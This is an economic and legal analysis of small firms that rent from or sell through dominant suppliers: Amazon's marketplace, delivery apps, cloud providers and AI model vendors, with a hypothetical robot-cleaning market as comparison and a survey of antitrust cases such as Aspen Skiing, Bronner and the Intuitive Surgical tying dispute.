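United made no shoes, and it gave competing shoe manufacturers nearly equal terms. But it was not neutral in the market for nails, tacks and eyelets, which it did sell. Until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1922, some of its leases required factories to buy their supplies from United. In 1953 the district court found that United still supplied much more than half of the demand for these products, mainly because of its power in machinery, and ordered it to sell that business.

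United Shoe Machinery may have had a commercial reason to treat shoe firms equally. Rey and Tirole point out that equal terms can help a monopolist keep its prices high.

Separation would bar a robot vendor from cleaning buildings, so it would have no crews of its own to favour. Without competitors, though, the vendor could still charge each cleaning firm most of what its robots saved it. The United decree tackled the lack of competitors more directly, through shorter leases, separate repair charges and a second-hand market. Those measures brought in 56 new machine makers, but nobody has shown that they made machines cheaper.

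## What happened to small firms that depend on online marketplaces?

Court records on the old machine makers hold few figures on what happened to small firms, but the data on online marketplaces are much better. Amazon opened its website to independent sellers in November 2000, and it sells its own stock alongside theirs. These sellers' share of the goods sold on the site first passed 60 percent at the end of 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

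Selling on Amazon resembles renting a robot from a vendor that also sells cleaning services. In both cases a small firm pays a larger company that competes with it and can see which parts of its business do well. But Amazon controls access to customers, whereas a robot vendor controls an input. A seller removed from Amazon keeps its stock but has to find new buyers, while a cleaning firm that loses its robots still has its contracts and can hire cleaners or rent from another maker. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) describes how Amazon removed Jack Nekhala from its site after he had spent about ten years selling a band that holds bed sheets in place.

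Amazon can also enter a seller's business more easily than a robot vendor can enter a cleaning firm's. Amazon can often order the same products from the same wholesaler, while a vendor would need local staff to take on a cleaning contract. For both reasons, Amazon's sellers are probably more exposed than cleaning firms that rent robots. The difference would shrink if human cleaners became scarce, or if robot vendors also owned the apps customers use to book cleaning.

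### Which products did Amazon start selling itself?

In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) measured how often Amazon starts selling products that only independent sellers had offered. They checked one in 200 products in the electronics, home and garden, toys, and sports departments. In June 2013 they found 163,853 products that Amazon didn't sell itself. By April 2014 it was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. At that rate, Amazon would start selling about 17 percent of such products within five years.

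Amazon chose successful products to sell itself. The odds that it would start selling a product rose by 18 percent with each doubling of the price, and were 25 percent higher for products rated above four stars than for products without ratings. They also rose with sales and with the number of sellers, perhaps because a product that many people sell is easy to buy wholesale. Amazon tended to avoid products that needed a lot of explaining. The odds fell by about 10 percent for each extra answer a month that sellers gave to shoppers' questions. A robot vendor might likewise leave irregular jobs to small firms.

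Amazon might have chosen popular products without looking at its sellers' data. Zhu and Liu can't rule this out, but they cite interviews with current and former executives which suggest it did look.

To measure the effects, the researchers matched each product Amazon had started selling with a similar one it hadn't. By April 2014, the products Amazon had started selling had better sales than the matched ones, and buyers paid $1.84 less for shipping on average. Prices and customer ratings were about the same. In both groups, more than 40 percent of the original sellers had stopped offering the product, but the share was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered. The researchers judged sales by Amazon's rankings, which count all sales of a product, including Amazon's own, so better sales don't mean that independent sellers did well.

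Sellers who had faced Amazon's entry also cut the total number of products they offered by 24 percent compared with other sellers. Amazon had entered only 1.6 of the average seller's sampled products, which makes this a strong reaction, but the sample was so small that Amazon may have entered many more. Zhu and Liu also had only two snapshots of each seller, so they couldn't check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking.

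### Does Amazon rank its own products higher?

Amazon resells other companies' products, as in Zhu and Liu's study, and also sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Economists have looked for self-preferencing mainly in how the site ranks these brands. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recorded what volunteers saw when they searched the site, and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable features. The advantage was 30 to 60 percent of the prominence a seller gains from a paid listing.

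Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions higher on average than their basic characteristics would predict, a large gap compared with those for 142 other popular brands.

At least part of the advantage that Amazon's products had in search rankings was probably Amazon's choice. The gap Waldfogel measured shrank from about 30 positions to 20 soon after the European Union made Amazon subject to a law against self-preferencing. Shoppers could also like the products for reasons researchers can't see, such as a low rate of returns, but their tastes are unlikely to have changed that quickly. However, researchers who scored each offer's visibility across the whole site, instead of its place in particular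 searches, found almost no self-preferencing in three countries' marketplaces.

### What would a ban do to customers?

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) tested what happens when Amazon's own brands disappear. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States and installed software that hid the brands from some of them, chosen at random. These shoppers chose products with similar prices, delivery and star ratings, but fewer reviews. They didn't search longer or spend more time on other retail sites.

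Even so, the researchers estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce the benefit shoppers get from shopping in the categories studied by 5.4 percent, or about 17 cents per search. The loss comes mostly from having fewer options, with only about a tenth due to other sellers raising their prices. Moving Amazon's brands down the rankings didn't help shoppers either, because a sizeable minority prefer those brands and like finding them near the top.

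The experiment lasted eight weeks, which is too short to show whether independent firms would launch better products if Amazon's brands were gone. It measured the benefit to shoppers, not to sellers. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

Gutiérrez (2022), in *The Welfare Consequences of Regulating Amazon*, used data on more than 100 product categories to simulate ways of regulating the company. In the simulations, splitting Amazon into a shop, a marketplace and a delivery company made both independent sellers and shoppers worse off. The shop cut its prices, but the marketplace and the delivery company raised their fees. Banning Amazon from reselling, as India has done, helped independent sellers but hurt shoppers and manufacturers. Making Amazon deliver sellers' goods at cost raised overall welfare only slightly, because Amazon increased its other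 fees.

These results depend on how Gutiérrez explains Amazon's fees. He calculates that a company maximizing immediate profit would have charged sellers about 40 percent in these categories, while Amazon charged 22 percent. He takes the gap as a sign that Amazon was still investing in attracting sellers and buyers. In his model, regulation could help more once a platform stops investing and starts taking profits.

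### Commission, advertising and delivery

Amazon's fees for sellers have risen a lot since its early years. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), an American group that campaigns for independent businesses, estimates the fees from Amazon's accounts. Its report *Amazon's Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* (2023) puts Amazon's share of American sellers' revenue at 19 percent in 2014, 35 percent in 2020 and 45 percent in the first half of 2023. A later ILSR memo, Knox and Milani's *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* (2026), puts it at 47 percent in 2025. The memo's figure of 41 percent for 2022 doesn't quite fit the earlier series, but both series rise.

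Figures from sellers are similar. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* examined a sample of sellers' accounts and found that Amazon's total cut of their revenue had passed 50 percent, up from 40 percent five years earlier.

Almost none of the increase came from the commission:

| Fee | Typical share of revenue, Marketplace Pulse | Average share in 2025, from Knox and Milani | Change |
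|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 15% | About 15% | Flat for over a decade |
| Advertising | Up to 15% | About 8% | Very little until about 2017 |
| Storage and delivery | 20–35% | About 24% | Up |

(Knox and Milani give the total and the combined figure for commission and advertising, and the rest of their column follows by subtraction.)

On a $20 toy, these averages come to $3 in commission, $1.60 for advertising and $4.80 for storage and delivery. That leaves the seller $10.60 to pay for the toy and everything else. At the 2014 rate, the seller would have kept $16.20, but many sellers then paid other companies for storage and postage, so part of the increase replaces those payments. Amazon points out that sellers have to pay only the commission and for a selling plan, which costs $39.99 a month or 99 cents per item. It says sellers choose the other services because they are good value.

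Advertising is better evidence of market power. Sellers who advertise mostly compete with each other for places on the same page, and according to ILSR, those who don't advertise also slip down the unpaid results. Commission and advertising together rose from 15 percent of revenue to 23 percent in about eight years. A robot vendor could similarly raise its total charges by keeping the monthly rent at $809 and charging extra for quick repairs or the latest software, and a regulator who watched only the rent would miss the increase.

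### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that 18 states and Puerto Rico are suing alongside it. They allege that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere. The FTC alleges that some contracts banned such discounts until 2019, and that since 2015 Amazon has been able to disqualify a seller from the "Buy Box" when it finds a lower price on another site. The Buy Box is the default offer behind the purchase buttons, and most sales go through it.

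If the allegation is true, a competing website can't win customers by charging sellers lower fees, because sellers are afraid to pass the saving on to shoppers. The rule would work much like United Shoe's extra charge for factories that switched to a competitor's machine. The FTC and the states put the cost to shoppers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

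No court has decided whether Amazon broke the law in this case. Judge John Chun is due to hear it in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. Each side asked him in October 2026 to narrow the case, and their final replies are due on 23 December. The trial may start later than planned, because the two sides have argued over whether delays in a Californian case should push it back, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports. In the Californian case, the state accuses Amazon of fixing prices through big brands. Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reports that a judge refused to order Amazon to stop the alleged conduct immediately, partly because the state hadn't shown that it was continuing.

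In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states alleged in a second federal suit that Amazon had secretly manipulated its advertising auctions and overcharged customers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If they prove it, competition between sellers does not explain all of the rise in their advertising bills.

### Restaurants and delivery apps

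Delivery apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats resemble robot vendors more than Amazon does, because they supply restaurants with labour as well as customers. Their full-service commission has typically been about 30 percent of the order. Since 2021 DoorDash has also sold a 15 percent plan, with a smaller delivery area and higher fees for the diner. Large chains negotiate lower rates.

Whether an app helps a restaurant depends on what share of its app orders are new. If a $30 meal needs $10 of ingredients and packaging, and the app takes a 30 percent commission, a new order brings in $11 towards wages and rent. But if the diner would otherwise have phoned and collected the meal, the restaurant would have kept $20, so it loses $9. It therefore gains from the app only if more than 45 percent of app orders are new. For a chain that pays 15 percent commission, the threshold is about 23 percent.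 In this example, if the share of new orders is between those two figures, the app helps the chain but hurts an independent restaurant that pays 30 percent.

Delivery apps helped independent restaurants that had no other way to serve customers during the pandemic. Manav Raj, Arun Sundararajan and Calum You used Uber's data to study small restaurants and found that their orders on Uber Eats rose sharply after dining rooms closed. Competition between restaurants on the app also increased.

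From 2020, many American cities capped the commissions that food delivery apps charge restaurants, usually at 15 percent. The apps recovered some of the money from diners. DoorDash, for example, added a $1.50 charge to orders in Chicago. Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang compared cities with and without caps and found that independent restaurants in the capped cities lost orders and revenue, while chains gained. The apps had raised delivery fees and become less likely to recommend independents, which now paid them less.

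A restaurant can lose orders under a cap and still make more profit. In the example, a 15 percent cap raises what the restaurant keeps on each app order from $11 to $15.50, so it would earn more even if it lost up to 29 percent of those orders. The economist Michael Sullivan modelled this trade-off and concluded that caps raise restaurants' profits overall but cost diners and apps more than restaurants gain. Caps therefore probably helped many restaurants a little at the expense of diners and apps, while moving some business to chains that didn't need help. San Francisco loosened its cap in 2022 and New York did so in 2025, so that restaurants could pay more for extra services.

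### The case for marketplaces

Defenders of online marketplaces argue that these sites make it easy to open a business. Someone with one product and no shop can reach a national market for 99 cents a sale. Amazon already had more than two million independent sellers in 2013. In their view, the sellers who complain about fees owe their businesses to the company that charges them.

Integration can also help customers, as with the cheaper shipping that Zhu and Liu found, and sometimes sellers. On the Chinese marketplace JD.com, independent sellers raised their prices by 1.2 percent and sold 4.8 percent more after the platform introduced competing products, according to research described by UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers suggest that JD.com enters only where there is enough demand for everyone. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, interprets even Zhu and Liu's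 results as a sign that Amazon enters mainly to strengthen competition and attract shoppers, which could bring more business to its other sellers.

The American technology think tank ITIF (2022) traces own brands to the 1800s and argues that rules against displaying them prominently would deprive shoppers of lower prices. Farronato and colleagues report that own brands make up almost 20 percent of products sold in physical shops, but only 2.5 percent of their participants' Amazon orders.

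The evidence supports much of this defence. Own brands are too small a part of Amazon's sales to have displaced many independent sellers, and shoppers get some benefit from them. But sellers on Amazon have fewer good alternatives than a brand dropped by one supermarket, which can usually try another. By Knox and Milani's figures, Amazon has more than 40 percent of American online sales, and Walmart, the next largest in their comparison, has 9 percent.

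Starting a business on Amazon is also easier than keeping one. Knox and Milani report that only 165,000 new sellers registered in 2025, over 40 percent fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number in at least a decade. Half of sales on the American site now go to 7,760 sellers, compared with 15,000 three years earlier. Amazon's fees may not be the main cause. Sellers based in China made up about half of the top 10,000 by 2023, and their low prices would make it hard for a small American shop to compete whatever fees Amazon charged.

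The JD.com result is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Liu's. The two platforms may behave differently, but the studies also measured different things. Sellers who stay on a platform can do better after it starts competing with them, even if others leave. Etro's interpretation is consistent with the gains for shoppers, but not with the affected sellers' decision to offer fewer products.

### Which outcome fits best?

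Of the three outcomes for small firms, the evidence best fits the squeeze, although it came after a long period in which the number of small sellers grew. Amazon began selling 3 percent of the sampled products itself within ten months, but sellers pay it fees on every sale. Delivery apps mostly don't prepare food themselves, but an independent restaurant can lose money at a 30 percent commission while a nearby chain makes a profit.

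Nobody has tracked small sellers' profits over the whole period, which weakens this conclusion. Sellers can pass higher fees on to shoppers, particularly if all their competitors pay them too, so a larger share for Amazon doesn't prove that sellers earn less. Similarly, if every cleaning firm in a city paid the same higher rent for robots, building managers would probably bear much of the cost. Firms whose larger competitors had negotiated a discount would be in the most trouble.

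## What does the cloud market show about renting from a few suppliers?

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, usually by the hour or by the amount used. A business that once had to buy servers and hire someone to run them can now rent the same capacity within minutes. Cloud rental resembles robot rental more than selling on Amazon's marketplace does, because the cloud company supplies an input and its customers find their own buyers.

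### Who rents out the computers?

Three American companies dominate the world market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these estimates from the market research firm Synergy:

| Supplier | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |

The combined share of the three largest cloud providers has barely changed in years. It was 61 percent in 2023 and 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and is now 61 percent again. Their shares alone contribute about 1,290 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, down from 1,410 a year earlier.

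New suppliers are still appearing. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, now has 3 percent of the market, and the AI company Anthropic has 2 percent. Spending on cloud services grew by 55 percent in a year to $168 billion a quarter, so a newcomer can grow without taking customers from other suppliers. But Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

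### What the British regulator found

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. Amazon and Microsoft alone contribute at least 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, which is the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

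Both companies had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, the return investors require to fund a business. Such returns would normally attract competitors, but the CMA found that newcomers were held back by the cost of data centres, most of which they couldn't recover if they failed, and by large suppliers' lower average costs. It also found that rented AI chips were not a substitute for ordinary cloud services. If so, the new AI suppliers add little competition for the business of a shop that wants to store its accounts.

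Fewer than 1 percent of customers change supplier each year. This may partly reflect satisfaction, since many customers praised the quality of the services, but the CMA also found obstacles to switching. Suppliers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, which most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each supplier's services also work differently, so a customer that switches may have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

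Egress fees probably matter more than the CMA's estimates suggest. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* assumes that a customer moves all its data once, but a customer may need to run both clouds during the move and pay to send data between them throughout.

Amazon's share has fallen even though few customers switch suppliers. Its cloud sales rose by 39 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the market grew faster. Suppliers in a growing market compete mainly for new work. Once growth slows, they may have less reason to keep prices low for customers who are unlikely to leave.

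The CMA did not object to every practice that ties customers to a supplier. Many customers get discounts for promising to spend a certain amount, but the CMA found that competing suppliers could profitably match these offers. It reached a similar conclusion about free credits for new customers, though it warned that larger credits could do harm in future.

### Microsoft's software licences

Microsoft is in a similar position to a robot vendor that runs its own cleaning crews. Amazon and Google need licences from Microsoft to offer cloud computers that run Windows Server and other Microsoft programs. Microsoft also rents out such computers, so it supplies its own competitors.

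The CMA found that the wholesale price Amazon and Google pay for some Microsoft programs can be higher than the price Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. This is like a vendor renting robots to cleaning firms for $20 an hour while selling the finished cleaning for $18. No independent firm could match that price, however efficient it was. Microsoft also withholds some products from Amazon and Google, and customers usually can't use Microsoft licences they already own on those companies' clouds.

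The CMA concluded that these practices made Amazon and Google less competitive. Customers use the programs far more on Microsoft's cloud than on the other two, and the CMA attributes at least part of the difference to the licences. It also found that Amazon's and Google's estimated profit margins on services that include the programs were consistent with partial foreclosure, in which competitors stay in the market on worse terms. It accepts that the margins are not conclusive evidence. Microsoft and Amazon rejected the CMA's findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

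### What regulators did next

The 2025 decision recommended that the CMA's board investigate whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator write rules for each company. The decision itself didn't order any changes.

The board chose not to open those investigations for now. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), Amazon and Microsoft had agreed to make switching cheaper. British customers who move even one service to another supplier now have 180 days to transfer their data without egress fees, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost for data transfers between them, a limit Microsoft had already introduced for its standard connections to comply with the EU Data Act.

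*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is making enough use of its new powers. The voluntary approach was faster, though, because several of the changes applied immediately, while an investigation takes about nine months and any rules come after that.

The approach didn't work for Microsoft's licences, where the board saw no material progress. In May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed to give the company strategic market status in that field. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The designation would not itself change the licences, although EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026)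 reports that cloud licensing is on the CMA's list for possible further work. The price gap could therefore last for years after the regulator identified it. Amazon and Google can survive that long, but a cleaning firm probably couldn't if it paid more for robots than its competitor charged for cleaning.

Cheaper data transfers haven't solved the technical problems either. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA asked both companies for further steps in October. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) adds that in November it began asking developers about the tools for controlling who can use a system and for running programs across many computers. Robot users could face a similar problem. A cleaning firm gains little from the right to export a building's map if another maker's robot can't read it.

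The European Commission has also opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as "gatekeepers" in cloud services, which would give them extra obligations under EU law. Brazil's competition authority is investigating Microsoft's conduct in business software and cloud computing, and Japan's is examining whether Microsoft makes it harder for customers to combine its cloud with other providers' clouds.

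### Did renting help small firms grow?

Small firms seem to have gained from the cloud even though they rented from powerful suppliers. The most detailed evidence is in *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2026), a revised version of a 2024 paper on French firms. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* combines government surveys from 2016 and 2018, each covering about 9,000 firms, with the firms' accounts and employment records. It compares five-year sales growth at firms that paid for cloud services and firms that didn't, allowing for differences in size, age, industry, region and existing technical staff.

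Sales grew faster at cloud users, and the difference was largest for small firms:

| Firm's position by sales | Extra sales growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Smaller than 90% of firms | 15.1% |
| In the middle | 11.7% |
| Larger than 90% of firms | 5.9% |

Most studies of computers, and of robots in factories, have found the opposite. A large firm saves less by renting because it can already spread the cost of its own servers and technicians over a lot of work.

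Caldarola and Fontanelli separated rented storage and computing power from rented software, such as accounting programs. They found that only the software benefited small firms more than big ones, and only if the small firms already used other digital tools. Small firms that rented software also shifted their workforce from manual and clerical workers towards technicians and managers.

This suggests that a robot may do little to help a small firm catch up unless it comes with mapping, scheduling and support. Even then, someone at the firm would need to know how to reorganise the work around it.

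The French study has two main weaknesses. The surveys recorded cloud use only at the end of each five-year period, so some firms may have bought cloud services because they had grown. To address this, Caldarola and Fontanelli used the frequency of lightning strikes as an instrument. Lightning damages broadband equipment and slows the spread of broadband, which makes cloud services harder to use. The results held up, but poor broadband can hurt a firm's sales in other ways. The surveys also left out firms with fewer than ten employees, including many cleaning businesses.

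Other research supports this, though much of it concerns young firms, which are not always small. DeStefano and colleagues (2025) studied British firms and used the arrival of fast fibre broadband in different areas to isolate the effect of the cloud. They found that cloud use made young firms grow faster, which they attribute to lower spending on IT equipment per employee. Jin and McElheran (2024) found that young firms gain the most from outsourcing IT in general. A new firm doesn't know how much equipment it will need, and by renting, it can avoid buying too much. A cleaning firm that doesn't know whether it will have three buildings next year or 12 would benefit in the same way from robots it could return.

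The cloud also seems to have made it easier to start a company. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) compared industries in which Amazon's cloud greatly reduced start-up costs with others in which it didn't. In the first group, investors began to back more young companies with smaller initial sums, because trying out an idea had become cheaper.

### How can both findings be true?

The growth studies compare firms that rent with firms that don't, while the CMA compares the actual market with a more competitive one. A small firm can be much better off renting at a high price than buying its own servers, and still pay more than it would if suppliers competed harder.

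As an illustration, the CMA calculates that cloud prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost British customers an extra £500 million or so a year. A firm that spends £2,000 a month on cloud services would then be overpaying by about £95 a month, probably far less than it would cost to employ someone to run its own servers.

The French firms used the cloud in the 2010s, when prices were falling sharply and suppliers were still building their customer base. The CMA examined a later period, when some prices rose and others fell. The studies therefore can't show how small firms will fare if growth slows and suppliers try to earn more from each customer.

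Most cloud customers also don't compete with their supplier. A bakery that rents accounting software from Microsoft has little reason to fear it as a competitor. Caldarola and Fontanelli found that French industries with more cloud use tended to be less concentrated. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a few suppliers can serve many small competing firms, as United Shoe did.

Robots could be a much larger part of a service firm's costs than cloud software is. If the cleaning firm with a $6,000 monthly contract and $600 left for its owner spends $120 on cloud software, a 5 percent overcharge costs it about $6. If it spends $3,000 on robots, the same overcharge costs about $143, almost a quarter of what the owner earns, unless the firm can pass it on to the building manager. A degree of market power that is tolerable in cloud computing could therefore do real damage to cleaning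 firms that rent robots.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Some technology companies compete with their cloud supplier. Elastic develops search software and sells it as an online service that customers can run on Amazon's cloud. In 2015 Amazon launched a competing service based on code that Elastic had published for anyone to use. Elastic changed its licence in 2021 to keep cloud companies from selling newer versions, and Amazon responded by developing its own version. Elastic survived, and its yearly revenue rose from about $430 million in its 2020 financial year to nearly $1.5 billion in 2025, though it might have grown faster without Amazon's competition.

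AI companies have moved into their customers' markets more quickly. Anthropic rents access to its Claude models to other software companies, including Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In February 2025 Anthropic introduced its own programming tool, Claude Code. Anysphere kept growing and said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. By then it had also released its own model, which made it less dependent on Anthropic. Cursor's users could already choose between several companies' models, so Anysphere was in a much stronger position than a warehouse that could get robots only from Kiva.

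Windsurf, another programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, when Anthropic cut it off at a few days' notice after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere and steer users to other models. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, which then regained access to Claude. The lost access was only one of Windsurf's problems, but it shows how quickly a supplier can withdraw. A cleaning firm that lost its robots at such short notice would probably be unable to complete its next shift.

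In early 2026 Anthropic released an add-on that lets Claude do routine legal work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and uses Claude in some of its own products, fell by more than 10% in a day. The fall reflects investors' fears and is not evidence that Thomson Reuters had lost customers.

As with Quiet Logistics, the survival of Elastic and Anysphere is a poor guide to the prospects of small service firms, because both companies had skilled engineers and access to investors' money.

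### Where robots differ from rented computers

A firm in a small town can use the same cloud services as one in London because technicians maintain the servers in the supplier's data centres. Robots break down in the customer's building, so the firm can only use robots that someone nearby can repair.

A cloud company can also switch a computer from one customer to another in seconds, so a small customer pays only for what it uses. A robot has to travel between customers by van. If moving a scrubber costs $60 and the scrubber then works for three hours, transport adds $20 an hour, as much as the wage the scrubber replaces in the cleaning example.

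Robots also wear out with use. A careless renter costs the vendor more in brushes, batteries and motors, so the vendor has a reason to monitor how customers treat its machines. But wear also gives renters regular chances to switch vendors, because a worn-out robot has to be replaced anyway. Cloud customers have no such replacement point, and leaving gets harder every year as they store more data. A robot's maps and cleaning records could also make switching harder if they work only with one maker's machines.

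A robot rental business may be easier to start than a cloud company. A newcomer can begin with 20 robots in one city and sell or move them if the business fails, while a data centre is a much larger commitment. This advantage applies mainly to companies that buy their robots from other makers.

Finally, robots can injure people. A vendor that might have to pay for an accident has good reason to insist on being able to supervise and stop its robots remotely. This control would also let it obstruct a cleaning firm it competes with. A serious accident could also lead a regulator or the maker to halt every robot of the same model. Cloud failures usually last hours, but a safety investigation could leave a firm that relies on one vendor without most of its robots for weeks.

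## Which rules could stop a dominant vendor from squeezing its customers?

If a vendor obstructs a cleaning firm it competes with, the firm might go to court. Its chances would depend on the country and, under some laws, on whether it had bought or rented its robots.

Most of these laws also apply only to vendors with market power. European courts presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant, and American courts usually look for a larger share before treating one as a monopolist. If four vendors each had a quarter of the market and charged high rents without colluding, most of these laws would not apply to any of them.

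### Refusing to supply, or supplying on worse terms

American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the damages award. Courts have since read the case narrowly, requiring the monopolist to have ended an existing, profitable arrangement and given up short-term profit to weaken a competitor.

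A cleaning firm that had rented robots for years might pass that test if the vendor cut it off and left the robots idle. The firm would struggle if the vendor moved the robots to its own crews, as Amazon did with Kiva's output, because the vendor could say it needed them. A firm the vendor had never supplied would have almost no case.

Slow or expensive supply is even harder to challenge. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of a competing phone company complained that Verizon, which owned the local network, had handled competitors' orders badly to hold them back. The Supreme Court held that this didn't break antitrust law. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for access to its lines, and its own customers so little, that they couldn't compete. The Court ruled that they had no claim if AT&T had no duty to supply them and its retail prices weren't below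 cost. A robot vendor could therefore probably rent out robots for $20 an hour and sell cleaning itself for $22 an hour. A firm that rented the robots and had $5 an hour of overhead would lose $3 an hour if it matched that price.

The main argument for this approach is that forced sharing gives a company less reason to develop a robot and its competitors less reason to develop their own. The case of Quiet Logistics supports the second point, since the company built a robot only because it was about to lose Kiva's. The Court also doubted that judges could set fair terms of supply and check them for years afterwards.

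European law is stricter, but not when a dominant firm simply refuses to supply. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse of dominance only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, has no objective justification and concerns something indispensable to that firm's business. The newspaper failed this test because it could also reach readers by post or through shops. A cleaning firm that was refused robots would probably lose for a similar reason as long as it could still hire human cleaners.

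A dominant vendor that has already opened its robots to outside firms has less freedom to refuse access. In the *Android Auto* case (2025), Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers run on its software for car screens. The Court ruled that this could be an abuse even if the app could succeed without Google, because Google had designed the system for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could defend itself by showing that access would endanger the system or be technically impossible. The drawback is that a cautious vendor might never rent out its robots.

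European courts also treat a margin squeeze, like the one in *linkLine*, as an abuse in its own right. They usually ask whether the dominant company's own downstream business could make a profit on the terms it offers competitors. Suppose a vendor rents out robots for $20 an hour, sells cleaning for $23.50 an hour and has hourly overhead of $3. Its own cleaning business could pay the rent and still make 50 cents an hour, so the vendor passes the test. Independent firms with $5 of overhead would lose $1.50 an hour at the same prices. The rule protects firms as efficient as the vendor, which many small firms may not be.

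A company can also control access to robots without making any. *Who Controls Physical AI?*, a 2026 article on robotics and antitrust law, calls this "orchestration power", meaning control over the interfaces through which AI directs physical work. The article finds it in the interfaces between robot makers and factories, AI companies' agent systems, robot-control models that anyone can download, and development tools like those of the chip maker Nvidia. For a cleaning firm, the bottleneck might be the software that assigns jobs to several brands of scrubber.

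The article argues that existing law on refusals, discriminatory terms and tying can deal with most of these problems, but warns against intervening where integration makes robots safer or more reliable. The warning is sensible, because a scrubber that takes commands from badly written outside software could hit someone. But a vendor that wants to keep competitors out will also cite safety, so the burden of proof matters. In Europe, the dominant company has to prove the danger. The article's claim about existing law seems weaker for the United States, where *Trinko* and *linkLine* rule out many complaints about poor terms before courts consider safety.

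### Tying repairs, parts and software to the robot

A vendor might instead make customers take its repairs or parts along with the robot. This is called tying, and American courts have long been more willing to stop it. Tying is illegal only if the seller uses market power in one product to make customers take a second, separate product, and this harms competition in the market for the second. In 1936 the Supreme Court stopped IBM from leasing its machines only to customers who used IBM's punched cards, so the law covers rented machines too.

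The most important current case concerns Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons steer from a console. The company has over 99 percent of the American market for robots used in keyhole surgery on soft tissue. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Judge Koh (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, describes how the company makes money from the instruments that attach to the robot's arms. Each instrument contains a counter that disables it after a set number of uses, typically ten. Intuitive says the limit is for engineering and safety reasons, but one of its founding business plans described earning recurring revenue from instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed.

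Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair business, began offering refurbished instruments in 2019 for 40 percent less than the price of new ones. Its partner Rebotix had learned to reset the counter and had found no loss of performance in a sample of instruments tested through 29 uses. About six hospitals signed up. Intuitive then warned them that they had broken their contracts and that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of them stopped using SIS.

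SIS sued in 2021. At the trial in January 2025, the judge decided that SIS had to meet extra conditions, including proof that hospitals hadn't generally known about the restrictions when they bought the robot and couldn't accurately work out its lifetime cost. SIS had no such evidence and conceded defeat. The appeals court reversed the result on 13 August 2026. It held that those conditions apply only if the maker faces competition when it sells the robot. A hospital that has no other robot to buy can't avoid the restrictions, even if it knows about them. The case now returns to the trial court. In October Intuitive agreed to pay $450 million to settle a separate class action by hospitals, according to Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*, though a judge still has to approve the deal.

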